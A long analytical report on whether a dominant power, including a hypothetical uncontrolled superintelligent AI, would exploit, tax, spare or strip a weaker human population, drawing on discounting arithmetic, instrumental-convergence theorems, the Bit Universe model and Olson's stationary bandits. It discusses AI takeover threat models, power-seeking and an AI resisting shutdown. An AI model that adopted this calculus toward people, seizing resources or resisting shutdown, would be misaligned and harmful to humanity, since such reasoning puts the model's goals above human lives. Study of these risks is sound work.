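# Would a Dominant Power Sustain, Exploit or Strip a Weaker Population?

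## The question, its terms and a way to count the costs

A power with full control over a weaker population can tax the people, enslave them, trade with them, leave them alone, or clear them away and use what they occupied. Conquerors, slaveholders and colonial governments have faced some version of this choice, and so does anyone who decides what to do with a herd or a forest. Writers on artificial intelligence ask which option a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would choose if people could no longer control it. Which of these courses would an efficient optimiser choose, and would the choice last as technology improves and resources grow scarce?

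An efficient optimiser is an agent that always takes whichever available course best serves its goals. Few real rulers come close, but treating a ruler as one is useful because it sets aside mistakes and habit and leaves only the incentives.

### The dominator and its options

A dominator is an agent, or a group acting as one, that can impose any treatment on a weaker population. The population may resist, and may burden the dominator considerably by doing so, but it cannot win. Five treatments cover most of what a dominator might do.

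Stripping means destroying the population, or its means of life, to use the matter, land and energy it takes up. A farmer who clears a wood to sow wheat does this to the animals in it, and he need not dislike them. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) describes the loss of species in much the same way. A developing state chooses among living assets as an investor would, keeping those that are valuable and grow fast, which pushes low-value or slow-growing ones towards extinction.

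Looting is taking whatever is there now, with no regard for what the population can produce later. Viking raids on coastal Europe are a clear example, and *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Thompson (2026), uses them to introduce how the strong behave towards the weak. Unlike a dominator that strips, looters leave survivors and the land behind.

Under sustained exploitation, the dominator keeps the population alive and productive and takes its surplus. Feudal lords who collected tribute from their serfs every year did this, as did slaveholders. According to Thompson, an enslaver has a claim to a person's output without paying the market price for it, and has the same reason as a tax collector to leave that person fit to work.

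Sparing the population means leaving it alive with enough to live on, even though the dominator gains nothing from it. Horses are an example. Their numbers fell steeply after the invention of the car, and the AI safety writer Soares (2023) remarks in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the ones that outlived their economic use are around because some people enjoy having them.

Trade means paying for what the population offers. Thompson imagines an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and buys it from its owners at the market price. A dominator could take the zinc for nothing, so it needs some special reason to pay, such as that nobody will mine the zinc unless they are paid first.

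### What a future gain is worth today

Most of these treatments differ in when the dominant power gains from them. Stripping and looting bring in a lot at once, while exploitation brings in a little every year. Comparing them requires working out what future gains are worth today, and the standard method is discounting.

Suppose money grows at 5% a year. Then £100 today becomes £105 in a year, so a promise of £100 in a year's time is worth 100/1.05 today, or about £95.24. If the £100 is due in two years, the promise is worth 100/1.05², or about £90.70. The 5% is the discount rate, written ρ. Multiplying an amount due in a year by the discount factor, δ = 1/(1+ρ), gives its value today. Here δ is about 0.952.

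Even a small discount rate has a large effect over a long period. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, sets the rate at 3.5% for the first thirty years and lowers it after that. At these rates, a benefit of £100 is worth £70.89 today if it arrives in ten years and £19.73 if it arrives in fifty.

Discounting can be justified by preference or by opportunity. HM Treasury's 3.5% rate is based on preference. It combines 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of some catastrophe, and 2% because people will probably be richer later and an extra pound will mean less to them. The opportunity argument is that money tied up in one project cannot earn a return in another. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) set out both approaches for the British government. They keep preference as the basis, use market returns as a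 check, and recommend a rate of 3%.

A dominator with no impatience, but with investments that double its resources every ten years, should still discount the future at about 7% a year, because that is the return on resources it holds now. Knowing that a dominator is patient is therefore not enough to determine its discount rate.

The other piece of arithmetic needed here is the present worth of a steady gain that never stops. Put £200 in an account at 5% and it pays £10 a year for ever without the £200 shrinking. A gain of £10 a year for ever must then be worth £200 today, which is 10/0.05. In general a steady gain of x per period, starting one period from now, is worth x/ρ. The proof takes two lines. Write the total as

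S = x/(1+ρ) + x/(1+ρ)² + x/(1+ρ)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1+ρ) turns the first term into x and the remaining terms into the original series, so (1+ρ)S = x + S. Subtracting S from both sides gives ρS = x, so S = x/ρ.

An endless stream of payments can have a finite price. *Stock and Bond Valuation*, a chapter of Ivo Welch's corporate finance textbook, gives the example of $2 a year forever, discounted at 10%. The formula gives a price of $20, of which the first fifty payments account for $19.83 and all later payments for 17 cents.

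Thompson counts the first payment as arriving now rather than one period from now, so the same stream is worth x/(1−δ), which equals x/ρ plus one extra x.

### An accounting rule

The rule below is original to this report and is meant only to organize the arguments. It compares keeping the population with stripping it.

On the side of keeping, the dominator gets a yield each period, y. It may also place some value on the population itself, v, as a horse lover does. Against these it pays upkeep, m, to keep the population alive and working, and a guarding cost, g, to watch it and to prevent revolt, escape and sabotage. If the people feed themselves, m is zero and y is only what they hand over. On the side of stripping there is one number, the clearing value, L: the one-off worth of everything the population occupies, less the cost of removing it. Keeping beats stripping when

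(y + v − m − g)/ρ > L

Suppose y = 10, m = 6, g = 1 and L = 50, and the dominator is indifferent, meaning that it places no value either way on what happens to the population for its own sake (v = 0). The population brings in a net 3 per period. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth 3/0.05 = 60, which is more than L, so the dominator keeps the population. At 10% it is worth only 30, so the dominator strips the population, even though the people are just as productive and their land is worth the same. The break-even rate is 3/50 = 6%.

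Multiplying through by ρ gives a form that is often easier to think with:

y + v − m − g > ρL

The right-hand side is what the dominator would earn each period if it cleared the population away and invested the proceeds. At a 10% return that is 5, compared with the 3 that the population brings in. So the dominator can earn more by clearing a population away even when that population more than covers its costs. Checking only whether the population "pays its way" would miss this.

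A population may also fail the earlier test. Olson (1993) notes in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that hunting and gathering peoples had little reason to keep slaves, since a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to cover the cost of guarding him. In the rule's terms, y − m − g was negative, so keeping captives was not worthwhile at any discount rate.

Sparing is the case where the population feeds itself and yields nothing. Both y and m drop out, and the dominator leaves it alone only if

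(v − g)/ρ > L

With v = 0 the left-hand side is at most zero, and it is negative if the population needs any watching. An indifferent dominator therefore never spares a population if L, the value of clearing it after the costs of removal, is above zero, however small. The population can be spared if the dominator cares about it somewhat. With g = 1, L = 50 and a rate of 5%, any v above 3.5 per period is enough. It can also be spared if L is negative, as with a scattered people on poor ground who would cost more to remove than the ground is worth.

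| Case | Net gain per period | ρ | Worth of keeping | L | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 5% | 60 | 50 | Keep |
| Higher discount rate | 3 | 10% | 30 | 50 | Strip |
| Yield falls from 10 to 9 | 2 | 5% | 40 | 50 | Strip |
| Clearing value rises to 70 | 3 | 5% | 60 | 70 | Strip |
| Feeds itself, yields nothing, v = 0 | −1 | 5% | −20 | 50 | Strip |
| Feeds itself, yields nothing, v = 4 | 3 | 5% | 60 | 50 | Keep |

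The rule does not cover the choice between looting and taxing people whom the dominator means to keep. Comparing one large haul followed by small ones with a steady, moderate take requires a model of how people respond when they lose everything.

### Stability and resource pressure

A treatment is stable if the dominator would not prefer any other available treatment, now or as conditions change. Whether this remains true as conditions change matters most. The first row of the table describes a dominator that is content to keep the population today, and the next three rows show small changes that would make it prefer another treatment.

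At 5%, the proceeds of clearing would earn 2.5 a period, so the population has to bring in more than that, and it brings in 3 after upkeep and guarding. Those costs take up most of the output and don't shrink with it, so a fall in y from 10 to 9.5 would use up the whole margin. Cheaper substitutes for the population's work could cause such a fall even if the people were as good at it as before, which is roughly what happened to horses.

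Now suppose the net gain declines slowly, starting at 3 next year and shrinking by 5% a year after that, with L fixed at 50 and ρ at 5%. Keeping the population for ever is worth 3/(0.05 + 0.05) = 30, well short of the 50 from stripping at once. The dominator does best to collect for four years, while the gain is still above 2.5, and then strip, which is worth about 51 in today's money. An observer during those four years would see a dominator that fed and protected its subjects, and might think the arrangement was permanent.

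The other threat is resource pressure. This is a rise in L, which is the worth of the population's land, energy and matter in their best other use. In the example, the arrangement survives until L reaches 60. L can reach that level without any change in the population if someone finds a better use for its land. A dominator that expects the rise has some reason to wait, since it can clear later at the higher value, but waiting only postpones the stripping.

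Resource pressure also affects whether the dominator spares the population. A v of 3.5 was just enough when L was 50, but when L is 500 the dominator would have to value the population at more than 26 a period. Affection for the population gives lasting protection only if it continues to outweigh what the dominator gives up by acting on it.

This calculation is meant to predict the dominant power's conduct, not to justify it. The people's own suffering or enjoyment counts only through v or through its effect on their output, and v is zero for an indifferent dominator however much they suffer. A result of "keep" does not mean that the people are treated well, since a slave plantation that makes a good profit easily passes the test.

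### Three views of the outcome

People disagree mainly about the sizes of these quantities. Soares argues that an indifferent optimiser strips what it controls, because the population's matter and energy have better uses and removing people is easier than watching them. Another view is that a patient ruler taxes instead of looting, because its future income depends on what its subjects continue to produce. Olson developed this idea to explain kings and warlords, and Thompson applies it to superintelligent AI. A third view is that a dominator with vast resources gives up almost nothing by sparing a population. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates the loss at well under a billionth of what the dominator will eventually have, so even a faint wish to keep the people alive could be enough.

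## The case that an indifferent optimiser strips what it controls

Under the accounting rule, an indifferent dominator clears away an idle population whenever it gains anything by doing so. Writers on AI safety reached the same conclusion by asking what a very powerful agent with no regard for people would do, given that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

### Omohundro's drives and Soares's "harvest both"

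Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't play chess when it is off. It also gathers space, time, free energy and matter so that it can play more and better chess, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others in the process. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with very different ends have reason to pursue many of the same means.

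One objection is that a superintelligence might go to the asteroids and the Sun, which hold far more matter and energy than the Earth, and leave people alone. Soares answers that it can harvest both, just as a person on a large salary still cashes a small cheque. Whether the biosphere is worth harvesting depends on whether it holds more energy than extraction would use, not on how it compares with the asteroids.

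This is right but incomplete, because "what it takes" has to include what the equipment could be doing elsewhere. If harvesting machines are scarce and a machine yields more on an asteroid, the agent sends it there first. The Earth is then spared until machines are plentiful or the better sites run out.

People could also die without anyone harvesting the Earth, because an agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors would leave the planet to freeze. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the AI would have to go out of its way to leave sunlight for the Earth. The Earth needs only a minute share of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky does not think this guarantees that an AI would leave it. He remarks in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not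 spare Earth* that a man with $170 billion will not hand over $77.18 just because he can afford to. Soares adds that an AI could have a reason not to spare people that does not depend on resources, since people who built one superintelligence might build a rival to it.

Both men still hold this view. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely consume the Earth for resources.

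### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to answer, among others, the physicist Frank Tipler, who had asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

Their universe has n regions, and people live in one of them. At each step region i is in some state sᵢ. The agent chooses an action aᵢ for every region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and on its present state:

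next state of region i = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The agent also has a pool of resources, including matter, energy and technology, which it divides among the regions at each step. The resources it allots to a region, Rᵢ, limit what it can do there. For example, it may need a drill to mine. Each action returns resources to the pool, written TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ), which may be more or less than the agent put in. The regions are connected only through this pool, which lets the agent gain energy in one region and use it in another.

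After a finite number of steps the agent stops, and only the final state counts. Each region has its own utility function Uᵢ, and the agent's total is the sum

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

A strategy is a full plan of actions and allotments, and the agent picks a feasible one with the highest U. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

The theorems use a few more terms. A null action produces no new resources, meaning TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. Leaving people alone is a null action. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some step, something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources up front. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for the other regions if it uses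 only resources that those plans leave idle. This condition accounts for the scarce harvesting machines, since a machine at work on an asteroid is not idle.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies when the agent is indifferent to region i, b is an optimal strategy, and region i contains a cheap lunch compatible with b. In that case, at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. The proof adds the cheap lunch to b. The plans elsewhere go ahead as before, and Uᵢ cannot fall because it is constant. The result is weak because a strategy that leaves the region alone may be equally good.

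Theorem 2 removes the tie. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose the proceeds of a compatible cheap lunch in region i would let it carry out a plan b in the other regions with

U(b) > u

Then every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent includes a non-null action in region i. The extra resources only have to be useful somewhere.

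Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region, up to a limit. Define

Δuᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|

where s and s′ range over all possible states of region i. This is the gap between the best and the worst that could happen there, by the agent's own lights. If

U(b) > u + Δuᵢ

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. To see why, take any strategy that draws nothing from the region. It scores at most u plus the highest value of Uᵢ. Harvesting scores at least U(b) plus the lowest value of Uᵢ. The difference is at least U(b) − u − Δuᵢ, which is above zero.

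Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that none of this is difficult and that readers who already agree with Omohundro will find it trivial. Theorem 3 is still useful because it shows that anyone who argues the agent would spare a region must establish either that the agent gains little from the region or that it cares about it a good deal. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argues for the first in a comment on Soares's post, saying the gain is so small that even a tiny preference for sparing the region would outweigh it.

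### The Bit Universe

To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy world in which every region is a row of m bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means the bit is used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent's utility from region i, Uᵢ, is the number of 1s in that region times a weight wᵢ.

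Take two regions of four bits. People live in region h, which reads 0, 0, 1, 1. Region a reads 0, 0, 0, 0. The agent is indifferent to h (wₕ = 0) and gives region a a weight of 1. If it leaves h alone, the best it can do is burn two of the bits in a and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a total of 2. Energy from h lets it do better:

| Bits burned in h | Most 1s the agent can end up with in a |
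|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that whenever the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. Suppose a strategy left two bits in h unburned. If a 0 remained in some other region, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned some bit outside h to get energy for its work. It could have burned the first of the two bits in h instead, and then burned the second to make sure that the bit outside h was a 1. Either way it would have done better, so the strategy was not optimal.

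The single-bit exception comes from ties. If we add a third region, also with a weight of 1, that contains one 0 and three used-up bits, there are five zeros outside h. The agent can burn all four bits in h and fix four of the zeros, or it can burn three bits in h and one of the zeros and fix the other four. Both plans give a total of 4, so the agent has no preference between them, and one bit in h survives if it happens to choose the second.

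If the agent in the two-region case cares about h, with wₕ = 0.25, then h can change its utility by at most Δuₕ = 4 × 0.25 = 1. Harvesting raises the total in region a from 2 to 4. Since 4 > 2 + 1, Theorem 3 applies, and the agent does burn all four bits. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. At wₕ = 0.6 it fails, yet the agent still does best by burning the two 0s in h and keeping the two 1s.

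With wₕ = 10 the agent stops taking from h and instead burns bits in a to turn the 0s in h into 1s, so h ends up as 1, 1, 1, 1. The inhabitants still lose out if they needed the 0s. In general, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in h whenever wₕ is above zero, because if there were two, the agent could burn one to convert the other. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent of this kind either uses up a region or remakes it to suit its own preferences. People do well only if those preferences closely match theirs.

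The same goes for v in the accounting rule. A large v protects people as they are only if it attaches to people as they are. A power that values a different version of them may change or replace them, just as someone who loves gardens may tear out a meadow to plant one.

### What the human region holds

Whether the theorems apply to the Earth depends on whether an optimiser could get more resources from it than it would use in extracting them. Using figures from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre holds another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. They find it implausible that harvesting this energy would use more than it yields, because people already readily draw a surplus from the biosphere.

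On these figures, all the living matter on a plot holds about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on it, and a year of that sunlight supplies more than thirty times as much. People's bodies are therefore a small part of the energy to be gained, although Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, which Soares quotes, is that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Most of the clearing value, L, comes from the ground that people occupy and the light that reaches it.

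The remark about surplus can also support the opposite conclusion. People draw a surplus from the biosphere by living in it and working it, which suggests that a dominator could collect something from the region while its inhabitants remain there.

### Premises that carry the weight

A non-null action is any action that brings in new resources, so collecting a tax counts as much as burning a forest. The theorems therefore show that an indifferent agent takes something from the region, but not that it strips the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent will trade or cooperate for as long as that gains it more than force would. They expect a sufficiently powerful agent to find some rearrangement that gains it even more, such as covering the land with robotic laboratories, but this is a judgment about technology that does not follow from the theorems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue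 for it separately on the book's website, where one of the two central points in *Resources for Chapter 5* is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

This gap doesn't show up in the Bit Universe because nothing there grows. Each bit yields one unit of energy, once. Suppose instead that the four bits in h, if left unburned, together produced one unit of energy per step. The indifferent agent could then collect energy for four steps and turn all of region a into 1s without burning anything. Since only the final state counts, it would lose nothing by waiting. An agent in a hurry would still burn h. In his blog post, Soares does assume that time matters, because extra energy early on makes for faster probes, which reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of range. The Bit Universe has no discount rate, so it cannot show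 how impatient an agent must be before it prefers burning h to collecting energy from it over time.

The model includes people only as part of a region's state. The agent knows the law by which that state changes, so the law could include a predictable riot as the result of some action. But the inhabitants of h cannot damage what the agent has built in another region, because regions affect one another only through the agent's own pool of resources. They also cannot bargain with the agent by anticipating its next action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a better model would be needed for other agents of similar power competing for the same resources.

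Because the model separates regions in this way, it also leaves out one of the ways Soares expects people to die. Collectors around the Sun would freeze the Earth as a side effect, but in the model nothing done to one region can damage another.

The agent in the model has a fixed utility function and always finds the best strategy. No real system can search every strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their results may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find. They claim only that a strong enough approximation would strip the region if it could work out how. They also mention designs that are not meant to maximise anything, such as systems that stop once a result is good enough, but doubt that these would be safe. MIRI, the research institute that Soares led when the paper appeared, defends the focus on goals by arguing that solving problems over a long horizon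 is essentially the same as pursuing goals. That may be so, but a system can pursue goals over a long horizon without maximising the sum of utilities across the universe.

The premise about search is true of an efficient optimiser by this report's definition. The case for stripping therefore depends on how well the premises about production, time and resistance can be supported, since the definition doesn't guarantee them.

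### What the critics leave standing

The philosopher Thorstad examined several "power-seeking theorems", including these three, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need the strong claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Theorems 1 and 2 cover only agents that do not care about people at all. Thorstad accepts the result for these agents and finds it unsurprising, comparing their treatment of people to his own treatment of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds to powder every morning.

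Thorstad objects mainly to the extension to agents that do care. The designers would presumably set the weight wₕ, and they could make it large. It is also odd that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity can only add up weighted bits. Philosophers have long worried about trade-offs that sacrifice one group to benefit another, and have proposed many ways to block them, such as rules that forbid certain acts outright or a ceiling on how much any gain can count. He suggests a simple version for AI, in which the agent estimates the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic and ignores any act for which that probability is too low.

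Part of this reply fails within the model, because a large wₕ produces 1, 1, 1, 1 whatever the inhabitants wanted. Designers would need to make the agent value the right things, not just value the region highly. But Thorstad is correct that the theorems give no reason to think designers cannot do this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assert that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and cite other work for support.

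Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, because something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not trying to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. He imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but no such bias towards acquiring resources. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for the atoms in your body, and collecting them would delay the delivery.

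The milk carrier is a counterexample to the claim that every goal leads to stripping. It is less of a problem for Theorem 2, which applies only when extra resources raise the agent's total, because they don't raise the milk carrier's. The objection about costs is also weaker for a dominator, which by definition cannot lose the contest. But Gallow warns that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that conquest would have little cost for a superintelligence is already making an assumption about its desires.

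Tarsney (2025) partly defends the older view in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Like Gallow, he assumes the agent's goals are random. He proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly would, the agent is almost certain to choose the wider position and will accept some risk to reach it.

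Most real choices give an agent some options and remove others, and Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals would do. An agent that would be happy with most outcomes mainly wants to rule out the few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please wants the means to bring about its few favourites. The uncertainty shrinks when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is.

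A dominator is already close to that position with respect to the population, and Tarsney's result does not settle what it will do from there. Power in his sense is a range of options, and sparing people is one of them. He also leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself has reason to take it from others. In his example of power without rivalry, a group of friends is ordering pizza and all of them would go along with whatever toppings anyone proposed, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody has lost any. A population's interests do conflict with the dominator's if it lives on land that the dominator wants for something else. But whether the dominator wants the land more than what the people on it can produce depends on yields and costs, which a theorem about power cannot determine.

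## The case that a patient ruler taxes instead of looting

Some rulers who cared only about their own income have protected the people they robbed. Olson noticed this while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large force led by a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson wondered why people would prefer a thief who stays to one who soon leaves.

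### Roving and stationary bandits

A roving bandit takes whatever he finds, since anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this have little reason to produce more than they need, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He will take a share of next year's harvest, so he leaves his subjects enough to make planting and saving worthwhile. He also forbids anyone to kill or maim them, because that would reduce his tax revenue. Olson calls this stake in their output an encompassing interest, and he compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, not to a wolf.

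McGuire and Olson (1996) proved formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that this stake limits what an autocrat takes and leads him to pay for public goods, such as order and roads. An example with invented numbers shows how the limit works. Suppose people would produce 120 a year if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1.2 because they work and invest less.

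| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to the subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 67.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best at a tax rate of 50%. Beyond that, he loses more from the fall in output than he gains from the higher rate. His subjects are still much worse off than they would be if he were gone and no other bandit took his place. Olson thinks that many real rulers taxed up to this point, including the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain.

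The same ruler will pay for some public goods. He receives half of any extra output, so he will spend 10 on a canal if it adds more than 20 to what his subjects produce. He won't build one that adds only 15, because he would get back 7.5, even though the canal would be worth building for society as a whole. In general, he stops spending when the last unit spent raises output by one divided by his share. In Olson's example, a ruler who takes a third stops when the last unit spent adds three units of output.

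Robinson (2001) points out in *When is a State Predatory?* that McGuire and Olson's ruler would take everything if people supplied the same labour and capital whatever the tax rate. In this theory, a dominator therefore has less reason to limit what it takes from people it can force to work at a set pace. It still has to feed them, but it need not leave them anything as an incentive.

### Short reigns and the fear of overthrow

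A ruler who does not expect to last has less reason to hold back from looting. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. Leaving discounting aside, a ruler who expects another twenty years in power can expect to collect 200 by taxing it. If he expects only five years, taxing it would bring in only 50, so he does better to seize the mill. Olson applies the same reasoning to rulers who refuse to repay loans or debase the coinage. An autocrat with no interest in future output behaves like a roving bandit.

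Nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise not to confiscate, so his subjects will invest less even if he means to keep his word, in case he changes his mind or his successor breaks the promise. Olson suggests that this is partly why people wished their kings a long life and accepted hereditary succession, since a king who cares about his heir looks further ahead.

Fear of overthrow can also keep taxes down. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Government as economic actor* models a dictator who spends $5 million a year on public services and keeps the rest of the taxes. If he collects $89 million a year, he can expect to last two years and keep a total of $168 million. If he collects only $26 million a year, he can expect to last eight years and keep the same total. He does best by collecting $57.5 million a year, which gives him five years and $262.5 million.

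A ruler whose subjects cannot remove it does not need to moderate its demands to stay in power. It would hold back only because taking more now reduces later output. Dictators can be overthrown, so their history may understate how harsh an unremovable ruler would be.

### Rulers who kept their subjects poor

Stalin and Mao ruled for decades, but neither seems to have been a careful manager of his tax base. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests in *Are stationary bandits better?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post, that they may have been maximising personal power or something even more idiosyncratic. He adds that a stationary bandit has more to lose than a roving one, so he might resist liberalisation harder for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him.

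Olson has a partial answer to the first point. Autocrats want armies, prestige and larger territories, all of which cost money, and he credits Stalin with a form of hidden taxation that let Soviet-type regimes take a larger share of output than any others had. But a ruler who wants revenue for power may still destroy productive people whom he considers dangerous. His encompassing interest protects his subjects only as long as their output is worth more to him than the security he would gain by getting rid of them.

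Robinson turned the second point into a model. A ruling group decides how much to spend on infrastructure, which raises output but also makes it easier for outsiders to organise and seize power. One more unit of spending is worthwhile for the rulers only if

extra income to the rulers > 1 + (rise in the chance of losing power) × (present worth of staying in power)

Suppose that spending one unit on roads would bring the rulers 1.5 units and raise their chance of being overthrown by one percentage point. If staying in power is worth 30 units to them, the added risk is an expected loss of 0.3. The unit spent plus this loss comes to 1.3, which is less than 1.5, so they build. More patient rulers value staying in power more because they give more weight to future years. If it is worth 100 units to them, the total rises to 2 and they don't build. In this model, a threatened ruling group that values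 the future more chooses policies that are worse for everyone else.

Robinson finds support in several dictatorships. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85% of the Dominican economy, which gave him about as encompassing an interest as a ruler can have, yet he avoided building roads to the villages. In Zaire, President Mobutu thought roads helped his opponents. By the late 1970s, only 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road that existed at independence were left. These are selected cases, and nobody can be sure how long the rulers expected to stay in power. Robinson also acknowledges that when infrastructure lasts, patience gives rulers reasons both to build it and not to, and that the model cannot determine which is stronger.

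Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. Growth creates an educated middle class that wants democracy, so a dictator invests while the country is poor and stops once the threat becomes serious. If he looks at least two periods ahead, each additional period of foresight lowers the level of development at which he stops. A dictator who looks only one period ahead may do even worse by his people, because he ignores most of the lasting value of what he builds. This contradicts Olson's expectation that prosperity rises steadily with a ruler's patience.

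Both models depend on the ruler being able to lose power. In Robinson's, a larger stake leads to better policy as long as nobody threatens to take over, so the objection is weaker against a dominator that is secure whatever its subjects do. It still partly applies if keeping subjects poor and scattered means fewer guards are needed. In the accounting rule, the dominator then gives up some yield, y, to lower the guarding cost, g. The subjects stay alive, but if y falls a long way, the dominator may do better by clearing them away.

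### Thompson's four models

Thompson works through four situations in which an indifferent superintelligent AI wants zinc that people own.

In the first, people can still punish the AI. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to respond. If a theft would cost them 50, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost 30, they will punish it. The AI foresees this and buys. If punishing would cost 70, they will accept the loss, so the AI steals. This AI is not yet a dominator, because people can impose a penalty it would rather avoid.

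In the second, no one can punish the AI, but it has equally strong rivals nearby, and people can move part of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI takes only a moderate amount so that people stay, because if it took everything, they would leave for good and its income would fall. This requires that people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that they do, for example because the rival has less use for zinc or is kinder. He does not consider that rivals might hurry to loot before anyone else can.

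The third situation is the closest to full domination. There is a single AI, and people cannot punish it or flee. It can trade, tax or steal. It never trades, because taxing brings in more. Let T be what it collects each period by taxing, S what it gets by taking everything now, and s what it gets in each later period from people who have lost everything and no longer bother to produce much. With δ as the discount factor, taxing for ever is worth T/(1−δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1−δ). Taxing is at least as good when

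T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is the discounted fall in its takings if it steals. Suppose S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10. Then the condition is 90δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least 0.78. Writing δ as 1/(1+ρ) turns the condition into

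T − s ≥ ρ(S − T)

Stealing brings in an extra 70 now, while taxing brings in an extra 20 every period from the next one on. The two are worth the same at a discount rate of about 29% per period, because 70 invested at that rate would earn 20 a period. The AI taxes at any rate up to that, so it does not need much patience.

A ruler who might lose power must be more patient to prefer taxing to looting. If an AI with δ = 0.95 also expects a 20% chance each period of losing control of the people, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and it loots. Olson makes the same point about short reigns.

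The condition also depends on s being well below T. If the AI could make people work just as hard after taking everything, s would rise to 30 and taxing would never be better than stealing. Thompson's monopolist needs people to work willingly, or at least gets much less from them by force.

### Paying in advance

In the fourth situation the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect next year's output. Thompson borrows a solution from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of armed traders, often 70 or 80 strong, travelled inland to buy ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages they could easily have robbed. The villagers responded by keeping almost nothing in stock. They asked the traders to pay in advance and gathered the goods afterwards.

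A trader could not steal rubber that was still in the forest. He also could not easily take back his payment, because it was usually cloth, tobacco or alcohol, which the villagers soon used up. Once he had paid, he had a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans, because they owed him rubber. By the end of the century, producers in the interior were supplying nearly $4 million of Angola's exports a year.

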